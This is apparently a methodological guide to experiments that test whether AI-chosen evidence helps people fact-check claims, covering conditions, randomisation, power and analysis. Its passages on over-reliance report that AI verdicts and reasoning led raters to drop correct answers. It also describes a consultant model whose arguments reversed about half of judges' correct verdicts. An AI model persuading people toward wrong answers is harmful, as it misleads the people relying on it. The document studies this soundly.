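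Instructions and warm-up tasks can also change the results. When Baiyere and colleagues had people unscramble words about truth and lies beforehand, uncurated evidence helped almost as much as curated evidence. Any warm-up task or advice to think critically should be the same in every condition.

Each extra comparison requires 84 more judges, so the invented team can't include them all and keeps its original three conditions. It will be able to tell whether each display is better than showing nothing, but not whether the ranker's passages are better than any other text from the same page. If the team could recruit enough judges for a fourth condition, merely related passages would be a good choice for testing the ranker.

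### Showing a verdict beside the evidence

Another problem with condition B is that its judges see the model's verdict as well as its argument. Suppose the model is right on 90 of the 120 claims. A judge who ignores the argument and always copies the verdict will be right 75% of the time on average. If every judge in condition B does this, and judges in condition A read their passages carefully and score 73%, condition B will appear to have the better evidence.

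Two more conditions, one showing only the verdict and one showing only the evidence, would separate the effects. Comparing the full display with the verdict alone shows what the evidence adds once people know the system's answer. Comparing the evidence alone with the baseline shows what the evidence does by itself. The evidence-only condition works well for quoted passages but less well for a written argument, which reveals its verdict in the first sentence even if the team removes the label. The useful addition for condition B is therefore the verdict alone.

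In the most thorough experiment of this kind, Jain and colleagues used an AI system to check sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The system split each sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotes, explained what the quotes implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. Its confidence in a verdict was the share of its sampled outputs that agreed with it. Because the output had fixed parts, the researchers could show some and hide others.

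They split their raters into ten non-overlapping groups averaging about 72 people each. One group had no AI help. A second saw the search queries and results, and a third saw these plus the selected quotes. Six groups saw various combinations of the quotes and reasoning, the verdicts and the confidence. The last saw the two opposed outputs. Raters in every group could also search the web themselves, so even the group without AI help had access to evidence, which makes it a tougher baseline than the invented study's.

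The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the system's confidence was 62% or lower. The system was right on only 60.5% of them. Three of the ten conditions show the pattern:

| Display | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

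The paper gives two figures for unaided accuracy, 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in the appendix. The lower figure is closer to the weighted average of the split results (0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%), so the gain from the quotes is probably six points rather than four. The 45% in the bottom row comes from a similar calculation, using the overall score and the 86%.

With the quotes, raters did better when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong (the rise from 61.5% to 64.0% in the latter case could be chance). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Adding the confidence score as well didn't prevent this. The search results without the quotes had no clear effect in either case, which suggests that selecting the quotes was the useful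 step.

Showing the verdict alone did less harm when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only the verdict were not significantly worse than unaided raters, although the result was close to the usual threshold for significance. Raters who also saw the confidence score or the reasoning were significantly worse. An explanation or a percentage makes the verdict look better founded, which gives people more reason to abandon their own view.

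The quotes in this experiment still reflected the system's opinion, because they came from an output that gave its preferred verdict. Perez and colleagues had shown that quotes alone can push people towards a wrong answer, but their agents chose sentences to persuade, and their readers had nothing else to go on. Jain and colleagues had trained their system to look for evidence for and against each claim, and their raters could open the web pages or search for more. Quotes are probably safe only under conditions like these. Another possibility, which Jain and colleagues raise, is that the system sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

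The six-point gain is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain. The *p*-value is .023, meaning that if the quotes had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline, which makes it more likely that at least one would differ this much by chance. A strict correction would require a *p*-value below about .006. The quotes were clearly better than the two opposed outputs and somewhat better than the verdict with its confidence, but not significantly better than any of the other displays. When Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus for accuracy, those with the quotes scored 72.4% and those without help 68.9%, which is not a significant difference.

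Which display works best also depends on how often the system is right. If the accuracies in the table held everywhere, the fuller display would do better than the quotes once the system was right on more than about 74% of sentences. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Jain and colleagues also found that some fuller displays worked better than quotes where the system was more confident. Their result is therefore good evidence for hiding the verdict on hard cases, but it doesn't show that hiding it is best in general.

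The researchers restricted the analysis to hard cases because they wanted people to handle only those. In a follow-up, 264 raters used the quotes, and the researchers took the majority vote on each low-confidence sentence. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the human votes came from unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone. The comparison with unaided raters isn't quite fair, since their votes came from an earlier experiment and many people in the follow-up had done the task before.

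### When the raters have had practice

The raters' experience affected their accuracy. Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with the same pool of raters, who by then had worked on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Unaided accuracy on the 280 hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, a slightly bigger improvement than the quotes had produced in the earlier wave.

The quotes no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now significantly reduced accuracy, to 70.0% (*p* = .004). A plausible explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the quotes added little, while the verdicts could still lead them to abandon correct answers.

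Practice may not fully explain the improvement. If weaker raters had lost interest and left the pool, average accuracy would have risen without anyone learning anything. People could also take part in several conditions in this wave, so the groups were less separate than before. A cleaner test would randomly assign new raters to a few hours of practice or none, then compare the displays in both groups.

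Whatever the cause, the same display helped one set of raters but did not help a more accurate set. Each judge in the invented study sees only 20 claims, so its results will apply to newcomers. A company that employs fact-checkers for months should test its displays on people with months of experience, and repeat the test as they improve.

### Whether to name the sources

A judge may want to know who published the evidence, as well as which system chose it. Many researchers hide the publisher, because people judge the same words differently depending on who they think said them. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans read uncontroversial sayings. They agreed more with a saying when the researchers attributed it to a politician from their own party. If judges could see the publisher and one system quoted more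 left-leaning newspapers, that system's score would depend partly on the judges' politics.

But a source's name can also be good evidence. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, asked people to judge popular news articles within 48 hours of publication. Four groups saw either the full article or only the headline and opening, with the source either hidden or shown. The full text and the source each helped people reach the same verdict as professional fact-checkers. The source helped most when people visited the article's own web page, where the design and advertisements may have given further hints. A study that hides these cues makes the task harder than it is in daily life, and may underestimate how well people can judge.

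Judges still think about sources when the names are hidden. In a trial run of Warren and colleagues' study, participants asked where the evidence came from. The researchers kept the names hidden to avoid bias, but added an instruction to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. In the main study, people still complained that documents with no source were hard to trust. Some tried to work out the source from the format, the language or, most often, the use of statistics. One participant wrote that they sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable.

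Without names, then, judges may rely on weaker clues. This could favour a system that tends to pick passages full of figures, even if the figures are irrelevant to the claim. Telling judges that the evidence is reliable is also a problem when some of it is wrong. The invented team could not honestly tell them that in condition B, where the model's paragraph about Torre repeats a false ranking.

If the real product will show sources, the best design is to show the source names to half the judges in each condition and hide them from the other half, as Aslett and colleagues did. This shows whether one system's advantage depends on the reputation of the sites it quotes, but it also halves the number of judges in each group.

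The invented team has an easier choice because all its passages come from Wikipedia, so the source names can't favour one passage over another. But the model's paragraph about Torre cites Wikipedia too, and if the ranker's passages appeared without a source, only condition B would benefit from the name. The team therefore prints "Wikipedia" above the passages in condition A. It leaves the model's citations unchanged, including any that Wikipedia doesn't support, because false citations are one way a real system can mislead people.

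## Assigning people and claims to conditions, and how many are needed

The invented team has 120 claims and stored evidence for conditions A and B, and must decide which people see which claims and evidence. If people could choose their own condition, those who like chatbots would tend to pick the language model's argument, and they may be better or worse than others at checking facts. Random assignment avoids this by having a computer pick each person's condition by chance. The groups then differ in skill and patience only by chance, and the team can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

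### What to randomise

A team can randomly assign people to conditions, claims to conditions, or both. Irons and colleagues assigned people, so each participant checked answers with only one kind of evidence: the full article, three retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. The invented study also assigns people to conditions, and all 120 claims appear in all three.

Assigning only the claims to conditions is weaker. Suppose every judge saw the same 60 claims with passages and the other 60 with arguments. If unaided accuracy varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, two random halves will typically differ in difficulty by about 2.7 points (15 × √(2/60)). Recruiting more people would not reduce this error. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) therefore advises researchers to show every item in every condition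 if they can.

To give each claim the same number of verdicts, the invented team shuffles the 60 true and 60 false claims and divides them into six packs, each with ten true and ten false claims. Six judges take one pack each. The team does this 14 times with new judges, so 84 judges see 20 claims each and every claim gets 14 verdicts. The team uses the same 84 packs in all three conditions, so no condition gets harder packs than another. Each judge sees the claims in a new random order, so that the same claims don't always come last, when judges are tired.

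Researchers should also recruit for all three conditions at the same time, because accuracy can change between waves. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 75.1% in the first wave and 82.7% in the last. Without a new baseline in each wave, the study could have credited a useless assistant with a gain of more than seven percentage points.

Another precaution is to fix the number of claims per person. Jain and colleagues paid raters for their time, so fast raters completed more tasks. In the ten-condition wave, they analysed only the first 42 tasks from each person so that fast raters would not dominate the results.

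### One condition per person, or several

The alternative is to show each person several conditions. The team would split the claims into three sets and rotate them:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of judges | Baseline | A | B |
| Second group | A | B | Baseline |
| Third group | B | Baseline | A |

Each claim appears equally often in each condition, and no judge sees the same claim twice. Because each judge works in all three conditions, a judge who is good at spotting false claims raises the scores in all of them, so this skill doesn't add noise to the differences between conditions.

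Testing each person under both conditions can make estimates much more precise. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed data from 453 people who said how much they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. When they used only each person's first answer, the estimated effect of the wording had a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.070 points on a three-point scale. With both answers, it fell to 0.033. Getting the same precision from one wording per person would take about four and a half times as many people.

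The danger is *carry-over*, which occurs when one condition changes how people behave in the next. A judge who catches the language model in an obvious mistake may distrust the passages that follow. Liu and Zhang show that for two conditions in two rounds, averaging over the rounds gives

*τ* + *δ*/2,

where *τ* is the true effect and *δ* is the difference in average carry-over between the two orders.

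Suppose passages raise accuracy by eight points. Judges who see passages first learn to look for exact figures, and this habit makes them four points more accurate in the no-evidence round that follows. Judges who start without evidence learn nothing that affects their second round. The difference between the conditions is then eight points in the first round and four in the second, so the average is six instead of eight. Tiredness that affects both orders equally would cancel out.

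Averaging the rounds whenever a test finds no carry-over is unsafe, because the test can miss carry-over that biases the average. Liu and Zhang showed this by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of people who had seen the two wordings in one of the orders. The standard test did not detect the change. They recommend that researchers argue in advance why carry-over should be about equal, and then report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result. The first round by itself is a valid experiment with one condition per person, so a team can fall back on it if it shows its conditions in blocks, but not if it switches conditions from claim to claim.

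In studies of AI-supplied evidence, carry-over is likely to be unequal, because people learn something from a persuasive but unreliable system that they don't learn from a list of passages. Most users of a fact-checking tool also see only one version of it. The invented team therefore gives each judge one condition, even though this requires more people. Warren and colleagues combined the two approaches by showing each person one type of explanation but showing everyone both correct and incorrect AI verdicts.

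### Asking for a verdict before the evidence

Asking for a verdict before and after the evidence in each trial shows who the evidence corrected and who it misled. If accuracy is 60% both times, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps the evidence corrected 20 people in 100 and misled 20 others.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports 223 sessions in which a model acting as a consultant argued against the judge's first verdict. Accuracy fell only from 62.8% to 58.7%, although about 60% of the verdicts changed. The consultant's arguments corrected 74.7% of the 83 verdicts that were initially wrong (about 62) and reversed 50.7% of the 140 that were initially right (about 71).

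People may change their minds after thinking about a claim for longer, even without new evidence, so a baseline group should also answer twice, with no evidence in between. Carro and colleagues used the first verdict instead of a separate no-evidence group, so some of their before-and-after gain for debate could come from the extra thinking time. This is less likely because judges in their consultancy condition also answered twice and didn't improve.

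A first verdict can also make estimates more precise, because it accounts for some of what people already knew. According to *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), a survey experiment that would need about 1,000 people without a first measurement needs only 200 to 600 with one. The reduction is smaller when first and second answers are only weakly correlated, as they are on claims people can only guess at. If the correlation is 0.3, the reduction is only about 9%.

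The main worry is that asking the first question changes the second answer. It may draw people's attention to certain considerations, make them want to appear consistent, or let them guess what the researchers hope to find. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six experiments that tested this and found little or no bias. Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 people and found that asking first made effects slightly but consistently smaller. They still recommend asking first for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

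These experiments were about political opinions, such as support for foreign aid, and the bias may be worse in studies of over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making people decide before they see AI advice reduced over-reliance. Asking for a first verdict could therefore lead a team to underestimate how often people are misled by a product that shows its answer straight away, so the invented team asks for only one verdict. A team with more money could ask a random half of its judges for a first verdict and measure the difference.

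### How many people

The number of judges depends on the smallest difference the team wants to be able to detect. The invented team chooses six points, for example 70% accuracy in one condition and 76% in another. It wants 80% *power*, which means that if the difference is real, 80 out of 100 such studies would find it statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If all the judgements were independent, the number needed in each condition would be

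*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.70 and 0.76, *n* is about 855.

But judgements from the same person aren't independent. Someone who is good at the task will be right on more of their 20 claims than someone who is careless, so 20 verdicts from one person contain less information than one verdict from each of 20 people. If the correlation between two verdicts by the same person is *ρ*, the team must multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per person. With 20 claims and a correlation of .05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × .05 = 1.95, so the team needs about 1,667 judgements per condition, or 84 people.

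The correlation is a guess until the team has data. If it is really .10, the team needs 124 people per condition. Under the original guess, giving each judge 40 claims instead of 20 would reduce the number per condition from 84 to 64, but the total number of judgements would rise by half and judges would be more tired. Halving the difference the study aims to detect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. With 16 judges per condition, as in Si and colleagues' study, the same calculation gives 80% power only for differences of about 14 points or more.

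The team needs more people because it assigns each person to only one condition. By the same calculation, if each judge's 20 claims were spread over all three conditions, about 122 people in total could be enough instead of 252, because differences in skill between judges would cancel out. This assumes that carry-over is equal and that each condition helps everyone by the same amount, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

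### The claims are a sample too

The team hopes the better system would also be better on similar claims beyond these 120, so it should treat its claims, like its judges, as a sample.

Suppose the effect of a condition varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently in each condition. The difference between two conditions then has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2) across claims. This variation alone contributes 14.1/√8 = 5 points to the standard error with eight claims, as in Warren and colleagues' study, and 1.3 points with 120 claims.

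If researchers ignore this variation, they will too often find effects that aren't there. In the invented study, the judges contribute a standard error of about 2.1 points. Suppose a study had the same standard error from judges but used only eight claims, and the two systems were equally good on average over all such claims. An analysis that accounted for the judges but not the claims would find a significant difference about 44% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 120 claims, it would still do so about 9% of the time.

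More people can't make up for having too few claims. The table shows the power to detect a six-point difference if each judge sees 20 claims and the other assumptions stay the same:

| Claims in the study | 84 judges per condition | 168 judges per condition | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 40% | 48% |
| 40 | 49% | 60% | 77% |
| 120 | 67% | 86% | Over 99% |

With eight claims, power could never exceed about 22%. Judd and colleagues describe the same kind of limit and suspect that many psychologists don't know about it. They cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people or statements to judge.

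The table also shows that the invented team's 84 judges per condition give 80% power for a conclusion about these particular 120 claims, but only 67% for a conclusion about claims of this kind in general. Reaching 80% for the general conclusion would take about 131 judges per condition. Using 240 claims, while still showing each judge only 20, would raise power to about 73% without any extra judging time. The team can't afford more judges and doesn't have time to check another 120 claims, so it keeps its design and reports both the 80% and 67% figures.

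A spread of 10 points may be too low for a condition that includes a model's argument. In Si and colleagues' study, correct explanations produced a 26-point gain, while wrong ones, about a quarter of the total, produced a 14-point loss. That difference alone would give the effect a standard deviation of about 17 points across claims.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use new items as well as new people, because a second study with the same items could reproduce results that are peculiar to those items.

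### A model with terms for judges and claims

A *mixed-effects logistic model* can take account of both samples at once. For judge *i* and claim *j*, let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that the verdict is correct. The model is

log[*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)] = *β*₀ + (*β*_A + *a*ⱼ)Aᵢ + (*β*_B + *b*ⱼ)Bᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct verdict, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Aᵢ is 1 if the judge is in condition A and 0 otherwise, and Bᵢ is defined the same way for condition B. The *β* terms are the averages the team wants to estimate. *u*ᵢ is how much better or worse this judge is than average, and *v*ⱼ is how easy the claim is without evidence. *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are how much more or less each kind of evidence helps on this claim than on average.

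In lme4, a package for the statistics program R, the model formula is

`correct ~ condition + (1 | judge) + (condition | claim)`

A common shortcut replaces the last term with `(1 | claim)`, which keeps *v*ⱼ but drops *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ. This is a mistake if the aim is to generalise to new claims. Judd and colleagues explain that differences in how easy the items are don't add to the uncertainty when every item appears in every condition. Variation in the effect from item to item does add to it, and the shortcut leaves that variation out. With only 14 verdicts per claim in each condition, the software may fail to fit the full model. If it fails, the team should first drop the correlations between *v*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, but keep the terms themselves.

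The team should also convert the model's predictions from log odds back to percentages, which readers will find easier to understand, and average them over judges and claims. A rise of about 0.31 in the log odds takes a condition from 70% to 76%, or from 50% to about 58%, but from 90% only to about 92%.

For simpler models there are formulas for the sample size. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) gives one for outcomes on a continuous scale. In four simulated checks of designs meant to have 90% power, the actual power was between 87.8% and 90.2%. For right-or-wrong verdicts and an unusual assignment scheme, simulating the whole study is more flexible:

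1. Choose plausible values for the average accuracies and for the spread of each term, from a pilot or earlier studies.
2. Draw random values for the judges and the claims, and use the model to calculate the probability of a correct verdict for every trial in the planned design.
3. Use those probabilities to generate a data file of right and wrong verdicts.
4. Fit the model to the file and record whether the difference between A and B is significant.
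5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate near 80% is accurate to about 2.5 points either way. The assumptions affect the estimate more than this error does, so the team should repeat the simulation with a larger spread between claims and a smaller effect.

### Why not to drop people who ignored the evidence

Some judges will never open the evidence. Removing them seems sensible, since they can't show whether it works, but it undoes the random assignment.

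Dropping judges who don't open the passages can make useless passages appear to raise accuracy. Suppose condition A and the baseline each have 84 judges, of whom 60 are careful and right 68% of the time, and 24 are careless and right 56% of the time. The passages in A stay hidden until the judge clicks on them and don't affect accuracy, so both conditions average 64.6%. If only the careful judges in A open the passages and the team drops the rest, accuracy in A rises to 68%. The baseline has no passages to open, so the team drops nobody there, and the passages appear to raise accuracy by more than three points.

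Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this kind of bias can go in either direction and be of any size. The same problem arises if researchers drop people or adjust results based on anything the condition could have affected, such as reading time or answers to a question about the evidence. Montgomery and colleagues found some form of this practice in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals.

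The safe analysis keeps everyone in the condition the computer assigned them to. It measures the effect of offering the evidence, which is what a designer needs to know if real users are also free to ignore it. To estimate the effect on people who open the evidence, a team can divide that effect by the share who open it. If offering evidence raises accuracy by four percentage points and 80% of judges open it, the effect on those judges is five points. This works only if the evidence has no effect on people who don't open it, so it would fail if the display showed the model's verdict even when its argument was closed.

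It is also hard to tell who has taken in the evidence. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three. Someone who misses one question may still have learned something from the tips. Their method combines three imperfect checks to estimate the effect on people who engaged with the material. One of its assumptions is that, for people who were given the material and engaged with it equally, mistakes on one check are unrelated to mistakes on another.

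Careless participants are easier to deal with before assignment. The research plan in *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) includes a question that seems to be about taste in films but contains an instruction to tick "Romance" and "Science Fiction". The analysis excludes anyone who fails. A check like this will wrongly remove some attentive people. In another survey that Nakamura and Imai discuss, the pass rates for four such checks ranged from 69% to 81%. But because the check comes before assignment, its mistakes affect all conditions alike, so they limit who the results apply to without biasing the comparison. The check may also make people wary, so it should come well before the first claim.

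People who quit halfway are a harder problem because the condition may have made them quit. If four of the 84 judges in a condition leave before giving any verdicts and the other 80 average 76%, the average for all 84 could have been anywhere from 72.4% to 77.1%. Replacing the four with new recruits restores the sample size but doesn't remove the bias, since they may be more patient than those who left. The team should report how many people started and finished in each condition, and how much the missing verdicts could change the result.

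### Judges who ask a chatbot

Online participants can paste a claim into a chatbot without telling anyone. This distorts results most in the baseline, where judges have nothing else to read. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time without evidence and 76% with passages (condition A), and a chatbot is right 95% of the time. If 30% of baseline judges and 10% of judges in condition A copy its answers, the two conditions will average 70.5% and 77.9%, shrinking a true difference of 16 points to about seven. Claims from a public collection such as FoolMeTwice are especially vulnerable because the answers may be in the chatbot's training data.

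Attention checks don't solve this, because a language model can follow an instruction to tick "Romance" and "Science Fiction" at least as well as a person, and software that controls a browser can fill in the whole questionnaire. The team can make outside help less attractive by asking people not to use it, explaining why, and keeping the task short. Warren and colleagues set a time limit partly to discourage people from doing their own research.

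The study's web page can also record when a judge switches to another window or copies the text of a claim. At the end, the team can ask whether people used other tools, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. These signs of outside help appear after assignment, so the team shouldn't use them to remove people from the main analysis. It can report how common they were in each condition and estimate how much outside help could have reduced the difference between conditions. For a firmer answer, the team could run a small version of the study in a supervised room. If unaided judges did much worse there than online, secret help online would be a likely reason.

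### Writing the plan down first

Each of these choices lets researchers favour the result they hoped for, often without noticing. If three conditions are equally good, comparing every pair still gives about a 12% chance of at least one significant difference. Checking the results five times during recruitment and stopping at the first significant difference raises the false-positive rate for a single comparison from 5% to about 14%.

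*Preregistration* means putting a dated plan in a public archive before collecting the data. The invented team's plan states that:

- the main comparison is accuracy in condition A against accuracy in condition B, and the comparisons with the baseline are secondary;
- recruitment stops at 84 judges per condition, and nobody looks at the results before then;
- one attention check comes before assignment, and the analysis includes everyone who passes it and is assigned to a condition;
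- the analysis uses the model above, with the correlations between the claim terms dropped if the software can't fit it.

A plan also makes it easier for readers to trust a result that the researchers didn't expect. Jordan and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that asking a question beforehand causes no bias, then reported that it did cause bias. Teams can still depart from a plan for good reasons, such as a claim that turns out to have the wrong label, but they should say so and publish the planned analysis beside the new one.

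## What judges are asked, how long they have and whether they get feedback

The hypothetical team still has to word the question judges will see and decide how long they may take and whether to tell them after each claim if they were right. Each choice can change how much an evidence system seems to help, even with the same claims and the same people.

### The answers on offer

Judges in the invented study press one of two buttons, "true" or "false", so every trial produces a verdict that is either right or wrong, and guessing is right about 50% of the time. The buttons don't distinguish a guess from a confident answer, so judges also report how confident they are.

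A "cannot tell" button would separate these judges, but the way the team scores that answer can change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose judges in condition A are right on 66% of claims, wrong on 14% and undecided on 20%, while judges in condition B are right on 74%, wrong on 24% and undecided on 2%. B leads by eight points on right verdicts. If the undecided judges had to guess and were right half the time, A would score 76% and B 75%. B also leaves judges with a false belief much more often. The button makes sense when a real user could put off the decision, such as an editor who can hold back a story, but tired judges can also use it to avoid working out an answer.

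How often people say they can't decide, when given that option, varies widely. In Alt and colleagues' small study, "can't decide" made up 23% of answers with one of the systems. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained research assistants labelling court files could answer "unclear", and 11 of their 8,400 answers were.

A scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true" picks up smaller changes of mind than a simple true-or-false verdict does. Jones and colleagues combined a choice between two answers with a confidence slider, which gave them a scale from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the advisor's answer). A judge whose confidence in an answer falls from 90% to 20% moves 70 points on this scale without changing the verdict. But a rating in the middle of a true-or-false scale can mean that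 the judge doesn't know, thinks the evidence is balanced, or thinks the claim is half true.

Judges also need to know what to base their answer on. Warren and colleagues told participants to disregard what they already knew and consider only the information on the screen, which comes close to asking whether the documents support the claim rather than whether it is true. Participants still reported using their own knowledge in 20% of decisions. The invented team can't give this instruction because judges in its baseline have only their own knowledge. The team instead asks "Is this claim true or false?" and tells everyone to use what they know and whatever is on the screen.

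### Asking whether to use the AI's answer

Warren and colleagues began with "true" and "false" but dropped them after a pilot in which five people thought aloud as they did the task, in sessions of about an hour. The first three sessions had no time limit, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation because they could settle the claim from the documents.

The researchers wanted to know how people use an AI's verdict, so they changed the answers to "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". Participants now had to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims, and to decide whether they could rely on the AI for this. The researchers also gave them five minutes per claim, after which the evidence and explanation disappeared and they had to decide. In two more sessions, people paid more attention to the AI. It isn't clear which change mattered,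 because the researchers made both at once and tried them on only two people.

In the main experiment, 208 crowdworkers each assessed eight claims. The AI's verdict was right on four claims and wrong on four. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
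|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Across the three groups, people used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly change these rates. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and those given no explanation were much more likely to do this. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document.

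These figures are higher than those in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, in which 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. A likely reason is that Warren and colleagues put their documents one click away on the same page. People who know they are evaluating an AI may also check more than usual.

The new question made people look at the AI, but the answers can no longer be used to measure their accuracy. "Do more research" includes people who thought the AI was wrong and people who couldn't decide. The researchers asked everyone who chose it for a reason, and those reasons could separate the two groups, but the 73% and 36% figures combine them. Choosing "Do more research" also had no penalty. Someone who chose it for all eight claims would never have accepted a wrong verdict, but would have learned nothing about the claims.

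The 36% doesn't measure over-reliance either, because nobody judged the claims without the AI, and some of the people who accepted a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone. Participants who refused to use a verdict did not necessarily doubt it. On a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, the AI correctly answered "false" but gave its certainty as 31%. A participant could agree with the verdict and still think 31% was too low to publish on. People used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower.

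Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helped people resist wrong verdicts. This is plausible, but everyone had access to the documents, so there was no comparison group. Some of the AI's errors were also easy to spot. For example, it labelled the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics true, although one of the two documents included the words "not all tea bags". The study had only four wrong verdicts, so one easy case can noticeably lower the 36%.

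The changed question helps designers learn when people will accept an AI's answer without checking further. A team that also needs to measure accuracy can first ask for a true-or-false verdict, then ask whether the judge would publish it without more research. The hypothetical team needs only the verdict.

### Whether judges may look things up

If judges may search the web, as Jain and colleagues' raters could, the study measures what an evidence system adds to people's own searching; otherwise, it measures what the system adds to what they already know. Either can be the right comparison, but the team has to choose one and enforce it in every condition.

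Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources such as Google or textbooks. When asked at the end, at least 25 of 1,171 participants across four experiments (about 2%) admitted they had. The real figure is probably higher, since some people won't admit it. The researchers excluded those who did admit it. Excluding people after random assignment is risky, but excluding so few can't have changed the results much.

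Worledge and colleagues had more control because they ran their study in person, with AI-assisted and unassisted participants in separate rooms. The invented team works online, so it forbids searching and puts all the evidence on the page.

### Ways to control time

The simplest approach is to set no time limit and record how long people take. This shows whether one kind of evidence is slower to use, as it did for Si and colleagues. But judges paid a flat fee have a reason to hurry, and some of the longest times will come from people who stepped away from the task.

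A time limit on each claim keeps judges on task and leaves them less time to search secretly for answers, and it need not rush them. Warren and colleagues' participants took just under 30 minutes on average for the whole study, including the instructions and questionnaire. That is less than four minutes per claim, so the five-minute limit probably affected only a minority of decisions.

With a total time limit, judges decide how to divide their time between items. Worledge and colleagues gave people ten minutes per court case to check seven legal requirements, so a minute saved on one requirement could be used on another. People often divide their time this way in real work. But a slow start leaves less time for later items, which is another reason to vary their order.

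Researchers can also make people wait before they answer, which can stop them from clicking straight through but doesn't ensure that they read. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) showed 251 people the first 150 words of each piece in pairs of opinion pieces and asked which of the two a human had written. The answer buttons stayed locked for ten seconds. A quarter of the answers came in under 10.6 seconds, which is too little time to read 300 words.

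None of these controls shows what extra time does to people's verdicts. For that, researchers have to assign different limits at random.

A time limit can also favour short evidence, even when longer evidence is better. Suppose a study has a one-minute cap, and one system supplies a 150-word argument while another supplies 600 words of source passages. Someone who reads 240 words a minute will finish the argument in under 40 seconds but read only 40% of the passages. If the sentence that settles the claim is equally likely to be anywhere in the passages, 60% of these readers will not reach it. The cap also makes both systems look less helpful than they are, because it hardly affects judges in the baseline, who have only the claim to read.

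Researchers usually base time limits on pilot times, but they differ in which times they use. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, wanted to put medical experts under time pressure. They first tried about seven seconds per image, which pilot participants found too short, and settled on ten seconds, the fastest pilot participant's average. Worledge and colleagues based their ten-minute limit on pilot averages. A limit near the average can cut off a large share of participants.

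A team that doesn't want to create time pressure should base its time limit on the slowest judgements in the slowest condition. In the invented team's pilot, 95% of judgements in condition A took less than two and a half minutes, and judgements in the other conditions were faster. The team therefore allows three minutes in all three conditions, and will report how many trials reach the limit in each.

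### When time runs out

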